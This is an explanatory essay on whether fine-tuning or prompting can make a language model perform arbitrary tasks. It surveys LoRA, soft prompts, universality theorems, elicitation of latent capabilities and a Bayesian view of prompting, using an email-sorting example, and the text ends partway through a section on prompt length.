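# Can fine-tuning make a language model do any task, and when does a stronger model make it unnecessary?

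## The two claims and the terms they depend on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, trains the network to predict text from a vast general collection and produces a base model, which only continues text. The developer then gives the model further general training, called post-training, so that it answers requests. Post-training includes methods such as instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. A customer with a particular job can start from a base model or a post-trained one, then write a prompt for it or train it further. Training the weights further on examples of one task or narrow field is called task-specific fine-tuning.

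People often pair two claims about fine-tuning. The first is that, with enough effort, it can make a pretrained model do nearly any task. The second is that a strong enough model needs no training for a particular task because a prompt is enough. Both claims are vaguer than they sound, and a small example helps make them precise.

### Six ways to get one job done

Suppose a firm wants a model to sort incoming email into five folders by the firm's own rules, which include a page of exceptions. For example, refund requests go to billing unless the sender mentions a lawyer, in which case they go to legal.

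The firm can write out the rules and put them before each email. Instructions or examples given as ordinary text are called a hard prompt, and they do not change the model's weights. If the prompt contains no worked examples, the setting is called zero-shot.

The firm can also include past emails, each labelled with the right folder. This is called few-shot prompting when there are a handful of examples, and many-shot when there are hundreds or more. The model picks up the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Its weights still do not change, so the firm has to send the examples again with every request. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) typically used 10 to 100 examples, the number that fit in the 2,048 tokens its model could read at once.

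A language model first turns each token it reads into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt consists of extra vectors that are trained directly instead of being produced from words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few of these vectors before the input and trained them on labelled examples, keeping all the model's weights frozen. For the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 trained numbers. The vectors need not correspond to any words, and the researchers mostly could not interpret the ones they got.

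LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the computation inside the network. Much of that computation multiplies a vector x by a large weight matrix W. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W has 12,288 rows and columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. With four columns in B and four rows in A, the two together hold 98,304. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the firm can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed.

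Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This gives training the most freedom to change the model, but each task then needs its own full-sized copy. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each copy took 350 gigabytes, compared with 35 megabytes per task for one of the LoRA versions that Hu and colleagues tested.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The firm could score each answer by whether an employee later had to move the email. Reinforcement learning differs from the other methods in its training signal. The signal doesn't determine which weights are trained, so a firm can use reinforcement learning to train a LoRA, or example answers to train all the weights.

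OpenAI's customer guides cover much of this range. *Model optimization* describes written instructions and example outputs, and *Supervised fine-tuning* lists classification, which includes email sorting, among the uses of training on example answers.

### From a model per task to a prompt per task

In 2018 the firm would have had little choice but to fine-tune. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained one network, BERT, on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eleven language tasks. To build a classifier, they attached a new output layer and adjusted all the weights together. Sorting into five folders with the larger BERT model would add 5,120 weights to the existing 340 million. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (Google's AI hardware). Labelled data was the main expense, because BERT learned each task from labelled examples rather than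 from a written instruction.

Brown and colleagues wanted to remove the need to fine-tune a model for each task. They argued that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, while people can learn a new task without that many. They also argued that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could come to rely on accidental patterns in it. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and received every task as text instead of being fine-tuned for it. It often performed worse than the best fine-tuned systems, but it could translate, answer questions, do short sums and unscramble words with a single set of weights. GPT-3 is a general model, built for all tasks, whereas a specialist model is fine-tuned for one task or field.

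### The two claims as arguments

The first claim, that enough effort will steer a pretrained model to nearly any task, rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Pretraining leaves in the model most of the knowledge and skill that useful tasks call for.
2. When the model fails at such a task, it usually lacks a cue that selects the right behaviour from the many it could produce.
3. A prompt, a few examples or a small change to the weights can supply the cue.
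4. So, with enough effort, someone can get the model to do nearly any task.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the first premise the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 hand-picked prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of commercial systems on 300 test prompts. The workers rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

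That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but the workers were reporting preferences, and people can prefer an answer for its style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used standardised tests instead. On mathematics and on questions that require linking several facts, a handful of examples was enough to get the style of the answers right, but scores kept rising as the researchers added more. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

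Part of this dispute was about words like "knowledge". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a quantity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. This length is defined both without a pretrained model and with one, whose weights don't count toward the program's length. The paper defines the hypothesis as true if, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program that uses the model can reach a high score. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the matrices of a LoRA, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale.

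This definition covers "many" tasks, and no premise in the list above justifies extending "many" or "most" to "nearly any", as the first claim does. The argument doesn't cover tasks that need something the model did not learn in pretraining. The definition also includes a target score, and the answer can change a lot with the target. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one image file, to get the open model Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems. Much larger programs did not substantially improve that score.

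The second claim, that a strong model makes task-specific fine-tuning unnecessary, builds on the first:

1. A stronger model has more of the abilities that tasks call for.
2. A stronger model also needs less information to select the right one.
3. So, for more and more tasks, an ordinary prompt carries enough information.
4. So task-specific fine-tuning adds little, and less with each generation of models.

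There is early evidence for premise 2. Across 42 benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so larger models got more out of the same kind of examples. Lester and colleagues saw a similar pattern with soft prompts. T5 needed more than one trained vector to do well at most sizes, but a single vector gave strong results at the largest size. Their results also count partly against the premise, because even that single vector had to be found by training, and trained soft prompts beat GPT-3's handwritten prompts by a wide margin.

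In May 2026, OpenAI gave this conclusion as its reason for winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. It told developers by email that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", as quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. This is good evidence about cost and demand among OpenAI's customers, but not about accuracy.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. Better results from prompting do not by themselves shrink the gain from fine-tuning, because a stronger model may also fine-tune better. The gain is the gap between the same model prompted and tuned, and premises 1 to 3 don't address the tuned model. General strength also can't supply private information such as the firm's page of exceptions. The firm has to provide that page either in a prompt, which it pays for with every email, or through training, which it pays for once and then again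 whenever the rules change.

One can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. The model might nearly always have the ability already, but for some tasks only training, even a small amount, might bring it out.

### Three readings of "can"

"A model can do any task" may mean that some setting of the weights or the prompt does the task. It is easy to accept that such weights exist for the email job, because a network with billions of weights has ample room for five folders and a page of rules. The shortest-program measure applies to this reading. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. The measure also excludes the work of finding the program.

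A more demanding reading is that a practical amount of data and search will find such a setting, but sometimes it doesn't. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of their larger model unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times from the same pretrained weights, with the data in a different order and a new output layer each time, and kept the best run. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for T5 models whose pretraining had consisted only of filling gaps in text. On many of the tasks, several mid-sized models never learned to output a permitted label and scored 0%. Training may have missed good soft prompts for those models, or none may have existed, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who needs a working system.

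The firm cares about a still stricter reading, which requires the result to be reliable enough to use and worth what it costs. A sorter that is right 97% of the time misfiles 60 emails out of 2,000. No one minds if those 60 are newsletters, but if they are letters from lawyers, the firm may decide that the model cannot do the job. A theorist who has proved that suitable weights exist will insist that it can, but this does not contradict the firm's view, because the two mean different things by "can".

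### Elicitation and teaching

When an intervention improves a model's performance on a task, it may have worked by elicitation or by teaching. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting or light training, while teaching means training that gives it knowledge or skill it did not have. A latent capability is an ability the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting.

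*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a zero-shot score cannot distinguish the two cases. The score depends only on the output, and a bad output can have many causes. Suppose the firm's emails are in Hungarian and its scoring script accepts only exact folder names. One model reads Hungarian well but replies with a helpful sentence about an invoice dispute. Another saw almost no Hungarian in pretraining and replies with a vague guess. Both models score zero. Ten examples in the prompt will probably fix the first model, but the second needs a great deal of Hungarian text.

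Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models on GSM8K. With a minimal prompt, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

A large gain from very little information points to elicitation. A large gain from a large training set could come from elicitation or from learning a new ability, and no gain from a few prompts may just mean that the prompts were poor. In later experiments, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how little is enough in trained parameters, and *Bits That Count* measures it in bits. Donoway and colleagues care about the distinction partly for safety, because people with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous latent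 ability, while an ability the model lacks is harder to add.

Repeated sampling is another way to look for hidden ability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that rarely succeeds on the first try may often succeed at least once in a hundred tries. Pass@k can overstate ability when guessing is easy. For example, picking one of five folders at random gives a pass@5 of about 67%.

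Many real jobs require both elicitation and teaching. The email sorter has to apply written rules with exceptions, which a good starting model can already do, and it has to follow this firm's rules, which the model has never seen. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning is learning a new task or recognising one from pretraining. For a job like this, it may be some of each.

### Which "base model" makes fine-tuning unnecessary

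In the strict sense, a base model has had only pretraining. But OpenAI uses the term with its customers to mean whatever model they would otherwise start fine-tuning from. The email that Sawers quotes praises "Newer base models like GPT-5.5" for following instructions and formats, and following instructions is what post-training is for. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also names GPT-5.5 as the replacement "base model" for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.

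The second claim is therefore about task-specific training on top of post-training, and it does not imply that a developer could stop after pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much post-training matters. Their best result on GSM8K with the pretrained Olmo3 7B took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. With the pretrained SmolLM3, a smaller open model, scores levelled off only at around 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. After post-training, program length made little difference to either model's score beyond 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

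The researchers acknowledge that some of that drop occurred because the developers of both models had included GSM8K's training data in post-training. To that extent, the developers had already done the task-specific training themselves.

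## What a model can be made to compute in principle

The broadest support for "any task" comes from mathematics. Several groups have proved that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, can perform every task in some very large class, given the right prompt or the right change to its weights. These theorems prove only that such a prompt or change exists, which is the weakest sense of "can". They differ a good deal in which weights stay fixed, what may vary, and how large the varying part must be.

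### A prompt as a program

A function is computable if some computer program, given enough time and memory, produces its value for every input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function. Its weights are the same for all functions and inputs. Each function has its own prompt, a finite string of ordinary tokens that works for inputs of any length. Computer scientists call a system with this power Turing-complete.

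The proof constructs the transformer by hand as an interpreter for a tiny programming language. The language works on two tapes, each an endless row of cells that hold 0 or 1, with a head that points to one cell. Its instructions move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell's value, or halt.

For example, ten such instructions are enough to flip every bit of an input of any length. Qiu and colleagues store each input bit in two cells, as 10 for a 0 and 11 for a 1, so that 00 can stand for blank tape. The program reads the first cell of a pair and halts if it holds 0. Otherwise it steps right, flips the second cell, steps right again and jumps back to the start of the program.

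The prompt is a list of these instructions. The transformer reads the list and the input, then generates text that records each step of the program's execution. This record replaces the tapes, because the weights never change and the network has no other memory. The network can work out from the record which instruction comes next and what the current cell holds. The first recorded steps copy the input onto a tape, and after the program halts, a simple procedure extracts the answer from the record.

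The simulation is fairly efficient, since the transformer needs on the order of t log t written steps to do what a Turing machine does in t steps. It also can't work just by looking up stored answers, because a finite network cannot memorise infinitely many functions and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs.

But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights for this one purpose, and the prompt must contain a complete algorithm. To sort the firm's email this way, someone would have to specify, cell by cell, how to tell a refund request from a complaint. The theorem is therefore useful for a task only if someone can write the program for it.

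The construction also idealises the network by assuming exact arithmetic and using "hardmax" attention, which picks out the highest-scoring earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every token some weight. In *Universal In-context Approximation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Petrov (2025) warns that replacing one with the other changes the model's properties substantially, because softmax spreads attention more thinly as the text grows.

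### Soft prompts as approximators

In the other theorems about prompts, a task is a function from vectors to vectors, and the model only has to match it closely. A family of models is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every margin of error, some member of the family matches the function to within that margin. In the classic theorems of the late 1980s, the members differ in their weights, whereas in the prompting theorems they share the same weights and differ only in the prompt.

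*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for soft prompts. It covers all Lipschitz functions from sequences to sequences, meaning those whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, so there are finitely many of each and therefore finitely many functions between them. The prompt encodes the index of the desired function, and the transformer uses it to look that function up.

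A small example shows how long the prompt must be. Suppose each input and output has two tokens, each token is two numbers, and the grid allows ten values per number. There are then 10,000 possible inputs and 10^40,000 possible functions. A prompt token on the same grid can take 100 values, so it takes 20,000 tokens to give every function its own prompt. A table listing the two output tokens for each of the 10,000 inputs would be the same length, so the prompt is effectively an answer table. For a smaller margin of error, the proof also needs a finer grid and a deeper transformer.

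In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed that the weights can stay the same at every level of precision, with only the prompt getting longer. Petrov had set out to prove that prompting has a hard limit. He spent some time looking for two functions that no single transformer could produce under different prompts, but found no such pair.

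The proof uses prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of the soft prompt that supplies trained vectors at every attention layer instead of only at the input. For each token, an attention head scores every token in view, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of "value" vectors computed from those tokens. If the inputs lie on a sphere, each trained vector can mark a point on it, and the points nearest an input get the highest scores. The output is then a blend of the values attached to nearby points. With enough points, one attention head can closely approximate any continuous function on the sphere. For functions of whole sequences, the proof uses a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

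Changing the network can make shorter prompts possible. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of tokens needed by replacing the activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside a layer, with a specially designed one. But a fixed number of vectors with a fixed number of digits can select only finitely many functions, so a short prompt needs more digits per vector to distinguish among more tasks.

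### Random weights are enough

Prompting can achieve universal approximation without the carefully built weights used in these proofs, as Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Their transformer has one attention layer with one head, and its weights are random and untrained. With probability 1 over the draw of the weights, a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any given Hölder function.

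A function f is Hölder if there are constants L and α, with α above 0 and at most 1, such that for every pair of inputs

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|^α.

When α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition again, which limits how steep the function can be. With a smaller α, the function can change more sharply, as the square root does near zero, but it still can't jump.

The proof makes attention imitate kernel regression, a method from the 1960s for estimating a function from examples. Given inputs x₁ to xₙ with known outputs y₁ to yₙ, the estimate at a new input x is a weighted average of the known outputs, with more weight on the examples closest to x:

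estimate(x) = Σ yᵢ · exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²) ÷ Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. An attention head also computes a weighted average, and its weights are also exponentials divided by their sum:

output(x) = Σ valueᵢ · exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(scoreᵢ).

It remains to choose one prompt vector pᵢ per example so that the values and scores agree. The exponent in the kernel formula expands to

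−|x|² / 2h² + x·xᵢ / h² − |xᵢ|² / 2h².

The first term is the same for every example, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The rest is a part proportional to x plus a constant, which is also the form of an attention score. Each pᵢ therefore has to satisfy one linear equation per coordinate of the input, one for the constant, and one to make its value equal yᵢ. For inputs with three coordinates, that makes five equations. The unknowns are the entries of pᵢ, and their number equals the network's width, which is 256 in the main experiments. The system has a solution as long as the five rows of coefficients are independent, and random rows are independent with probability 1.

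One discrepancy remains: the input token also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Hsu and Lai add a constant β to the score of every prompt vector, which multiplies the vectors' weights by e^β and makes the unwanted term negligible.

Up to logarithmic factors, the average squared error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on, and no method can guarantee a better rate from noisy examples of this kind. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, which has dimension 2, with α = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n, so a prompt 100 times as long cuts the error to a tenth. The rate becomes very slow in high dimensions. With d = 20 and α = 1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many vectors.

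The vectors also get larger, because more examples require a narrower kernel, which needs larger scores. On the sphere, the size of each vector grows as √n. Widening the network helps at first, because it spreads the same few equations over more unknowns, so the entries can be smaller. But in a fully random network, extra width also strengthens the input's attention to itself, so β has to grow. The bound on vector size on the sphere is proportional to √n/w + √w, where w is the width. In Hsu and Lai's experiments, the largest prompt vector first shrank and then grew as the network got wider.

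Hsu and Lai also compared their constructed prompts with prompts trained by gradient descent, the usual method. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts did slightly better than the constructed ones. When the input and output maps were random as well, training produced no useful prompts, while the constructed prompts matched kernel regression almost exactly. They attribute the failure to the random weights making the attention scores too large for gradient descent to handle.

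An older experiment on a full-sized architecture had a similar outcome. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used trained prefixes to test what information the language model GPT-2 holds. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common class. On the pretrained model, they did better than the other probes tested.

Hsu and Lai's theorem also covers only single-token inputs. For longer inputs, Wang and colleagues proved that there can be datasets that a given single-layer transformer won't reproduce with any soft prompt, however long. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives further limits from a Bayesian account of prompting.

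### How large a LoRA has to be

LoRA changes the weights, so the corresponding question is how large the change must be. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, answered it for fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers and have no attention. They measured size by rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. Under mild conditions, which random weights meet with probability 1, a LoRA can make a frozen network reproduce any shallower target network of the same width exactly if

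rank ≥ width × (depth of target ÷ depth of frozen network).

In the simplest case, each layer only multiplies by a matrix, and 16 frozen layers have to imitate one target layer. A rank-256 change to each of the 16 layers can change their combined product by a matrix of rank up to 16 × 256 = 4,096. If the layers are 4,096 wide, that is enough to turn the product into any matrix. Real layers also set negative numbers to zero, so Zeng and Lee let the LoRA adjust each layer's biases (constants added to its output), and they raise the biases until no intermediate value is negative. The first 15 layers then behave as plain multiplications.

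A frozen network of width 4,096 and depth 32 has two such groups of 16 layers, so it can imitate any target of depth 2 with a LoRA of rank 256. Although this rank is only a sixteenth of the width, the added matrices hold about 67 million trained numbers, twice the target network's roughly 34 million weights. The theorem can allow random frozen weights because the LoRA is large enough to hold the whole target.

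Which layers are trained also matters. Zeng and Lee proved that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, tuning the later layers cannot exactly reproduce even a one-layer target.

"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that LoRA with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) can turn one transformer into another of the same size. The proof covers transformers without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. With an embedding size of 4,096, a rank of 2,048 is enough. At that rank, LoRA's two matrices, B and A, together contain as many numbers as the square matrix they modify, so LoRA saves nothing over training that matrix in full.

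People use far smaller ranks than the general guarantee requires. The 35-megabyte LoRA that Hu and colleagues tested on GPT-3 had rank 4, while the guarantee requires rank 6,144, half of GPT-3's embedding size. When such a small LoRA works, the pretrained weights were probably already close to weights that do the task. Zeng and Lee's more detailed bounds fit this explanation, because the rank they require depends on the difference between the frozen model and the target. In their experiments with linear networks of width 16, the error fell to almost zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts, and pretraining on the target task lowered the rank needed.

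### What one pass cannot do

A transformer's number of layers also sets a limit that no prompt or fine-tuning can remove. A model with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation before it produces a token, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Within each round, it processes all the tokens in parallel. This suits tasks that split into independent parts, but not tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. One such task is working out the output of a circuit described in the prompt, where logic gates take their inputs from earlier gates.

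William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared transformers with threshold circuits, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are 1. They showed that fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute anything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists generally assume that such circuits cannot solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. On that assumption, no choice of weights lets such a transformer evaluate logic circuits of every length in one pass.

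A model can get past the limit by writing intermediate steps, because each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers. As Petrov recounts, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate T steps of a Turing machine if it writes a number of tokens proportional to T. Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer also depends on writing intermediate tokens.

This limit is consistent with the approximation theorems, which fix the input length in advance or let the model's depth grow with it. Merrill and Sabharwal's result concerns a single model that must handle inputs of every length, so it doesn't show that a particular model will fail on a circuit of 50 gates. A firm whose model fails at a long chain of reasoning should try letting it write out the steps before paying for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model to answer immediately may improve results on short cases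 but cannot remove the limit on long ones.

### Why existence explains so little

| Theorem | Frozen weights | What varies | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Built by hand to run programs | Hard prompt | Any computable function, with written steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Built by hand for a chosen precision | Soft prompt | Lipschitz functions of sequences |
| Petrov and colleagues | Built by hand for all precisions | Prefix vectors | Continuous functions |
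| Hsu and Lai | Random | Soft prompt, one vector per example | Hölder functions of one input token |
| Zeng and Lee | Almost any, including random | LoRA matrices and biases | Any shallower fully connected network |

None of these theorems requires weights trained on text, so they are poor support for the claim that a strong model needs no fine-tuning. A capable model can sort the firm's email from a page of instructions, unlike a network with random weights. If suitable prompts or LoRAs exist for both, their existence doesn't explain this difference.

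A more plausible difference is how much the prompt has to contain. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt carries all the information about the task, and the network only averages over nearby examples. It generalises to a new input only if that input lies close to examples with similar answers. In a random network, the vector for "refund" is no closer to the vector for "reimbursement" than to the one for "giraffe", so a labelled email about refunds doesn't help the network classify an email about reimbursements. Pretraining moves the vectors for related words and sentences closer together, so a few examples can be enough to classify many emails.

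The theorems also don't show how to find the right setting. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave out optimisation and generalisation. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, a survey of this literature by Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), describes universality guarantees as "often existential and silent on optimization" and lists learnability and the amount of data required among the open questions.

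The theorems show that the transformer architecture does not itself prevent a model with frozen weights from taking on new tasks, since some weights make this possible. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent can produce such weights, and whether models pretrained on internet text have them.

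## Which tasks a prompt can reach in a pretrained model

Pretraining sets a model's weights before anyone writes a prompt, and it trains the model to predict text, not to run programs or look up answers. The tasks a prompt can reach depend on what the model learns from this training. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer an account in which the prompt is evidence about the task.

### A prompt as evidence

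Suppose training draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network to predict each next token, then repeats this with many other tasks. Nothing in the sequence names the task, so good prediction requires inferring it from the tokens so far. The best way to do this is Bayesian: assign each task τ a probability given the context x,

P(τ | x) ∝ P(τ) · P(x | τ),

and average the tasks' predictions using those probabilities. Here P(τ) is the task's share of pretraining, and P(x | τ) is the chance that the task would produce this context. A large enough network, trained for long enough, comes to predict almost exactly as this ideal predictor would.

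A prompt adds tokens to x, which makes some tasks more probable and others less. Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if it makes the model predict the target task about as well as possible. For the ideal predictor, an optimal prompt always exists if the target is a single task with non-zero probability in pretraining and the prompt can be long enough.

They tested this on coin flips, where one can calculate the ideal prediction exactly. Each pretraining sequence came from one coin, whose bias (its chance of landing heads) was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For such coins, the ideal predictor follows a rule that goes back to Laplace:

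chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2).

If the target is a coin with bias 0.2, a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads gives a prediction of 21/102, or about 0.206, and a prompt of 10,000 flips with 2,000 heads gives 0.2001. The longer prompt also makes the prediction more stable. Ten heads in a row would raise it to 0.277 after the short prompt, but only to 0.201 after the long one.

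### Two coins instead of one

With one small change to the target, no prompt works. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and flips it repeatedly. After ten heads in a row, the 0.8 coin is about a million times more likely than the other, so the right prediction for the next flip is a 0.80 chance of heads. The unprompted predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because in its pretraining such a run often came from a coin with a heads probability above 0.9.

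One might try a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails, since the two coins are equally likely. Laplace's rule gives these predictions:

| Flips after the prompt | Correct for the two coins | No prompt | Prompt of 2 heads, 2 tails | Prompt of 50 heads, 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
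| 30 heads | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The four-flip prompt comes close to the right prediction after ten heads but is wrong before and after that point. The 100-flip prompt is worse because it is strong evidence for a fair coin, which is not one of the two coins. A prompt made mostly of heads would select the 0.8 coin, which is the wrong coin half the time.

The task needs a distribution over biases with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and very little between them. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor's distribution is proportional to θ^h(1 − θ)^(n−h), where θ is the bias. That curve has a single peak, at h/n, for every prompt, and more flips only make it narrower. Other kinds of pretraining can allow two peaks. For instance, if pretraining had included only coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely.

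Genewein and colleagues identify a further limit, for tasks that are substantially new. A task with zero probability in pretraining keeps zero probability whatever the prompt, because the formula multiplies by P(τ). This matters only if no pretraining task behaves similarly. For example, a coin with a bias of exactly 0.2 may never have come up in pretraining, but one with a bias of 0.2001 is close enough. However, no sequence of flips can prompt the ideal coin predictor to predict strict alternation between heads and tails. After 1,000 alternating flips, Laplace's rule still gives 0.5, because it uses the number of heads and ignores their order.

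The experiments used a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. The researchers compared several kinds of six-position prompt with several ways of tuning the weights. For the single coin, they tried all 64 hard prompts of six flips. None reached the ideal score, which isn't surprising because one head in six flips gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125. A soft prompt of six trained vectors reached it on both networks. The vectors put the network into internal states that no short sequence of real flips produces.

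On the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved the predictions but never reached the ideal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it on both networks, and so did a rank-4 LoRA on the transformer. The Bayesian theory covers only hard prompts, so it left open whether trained vectors could get around the limit, and here they did not. The result depends on the network, though. A soft prompt brought an untrained transformer fairly close to the ideal on the same mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning.

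### How much a hard prompt can specify

The coin predictor's limits come from its pretraining, but hard prompts also have a limit that applies to every model. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only V^k prompts of length k, so prompts of that length can make a model with fixed weights perform at most V^k tasks.

Suppose a firm has a million emails, each labelled yes or no, and the labels follow no rule. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to label them. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a prompt that specifies all the labels needs at least about 60,000 tokens. A better model can't shorten that prompt for every possible labelling. A rank-4 LoRA on a single 12,288-wide matrix holds about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits per number, so it has room for the labels, though training might not manage to store them. If the labels follow a page of rules, a prompt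 containing that page is enough for a model that can apply them.

A soft prompt can produce far more different completions per position than a prompt made of ordinary tokens. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA-7B as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively. But Wang and colleagues proved that, for a single-layer transformer, the number of trained values in a soft prompt must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples to be memorised, while for LoRA a proportional number is enough.

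### Prompts that are too short or too long

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied hard prompts that are much shorter or much longer than the answer. It measured success by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero. The prompt may strongly influence the opening of the answer, but later tokens depend more and more on the text already written.

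The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it leaves plenty of room for short prompts that select a behaviour the model already has. Suppose a model would begin its answer in French only once in a thousand times, and a short prompt asks for French. Without the prompt, the first French word has a loss of about 6.9. Once a few French words are in place, the model continues in French anyway, so over a 1,000-token answer that loss averages out to 0.007 per token. The prompt therefore hardly changes the average loss, but it determines whether the user gets a usable answer. The theorem does count against short prompts when the difficulty is spread through the whole answer, as in a long proof.

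A prompt can also be too long, because the query's share of the softmax attention can shrink as the prompt grows. Yu and colleagues proved that, beyond some length, a prompt that produces a given answer to one query gives that answer nearly the same probability for any other query with the same length and last token.

The prompt length required depends on the model, and the proof's constants grow exponentially with the size of the attention scores. For example, if scores range from −5 to 5, one query token can receive e^10, or about 22,000, times as much attention as a prompt token. A 100-token email could therefore receive half of a head's attention even with a prompt of 2.2 million tokens, so the theorem gives no reason to worry about a ten-page prompt.

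Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. They compared a generic instruction to give a strict step-by-step proof, a hint for the particular problem, and a long prompt with the hints for all 90 problems. The numbers of problems solved on the first attempt were:

| Model | No prompt | Generic instruction | Matching hint | All 90 hints |
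|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

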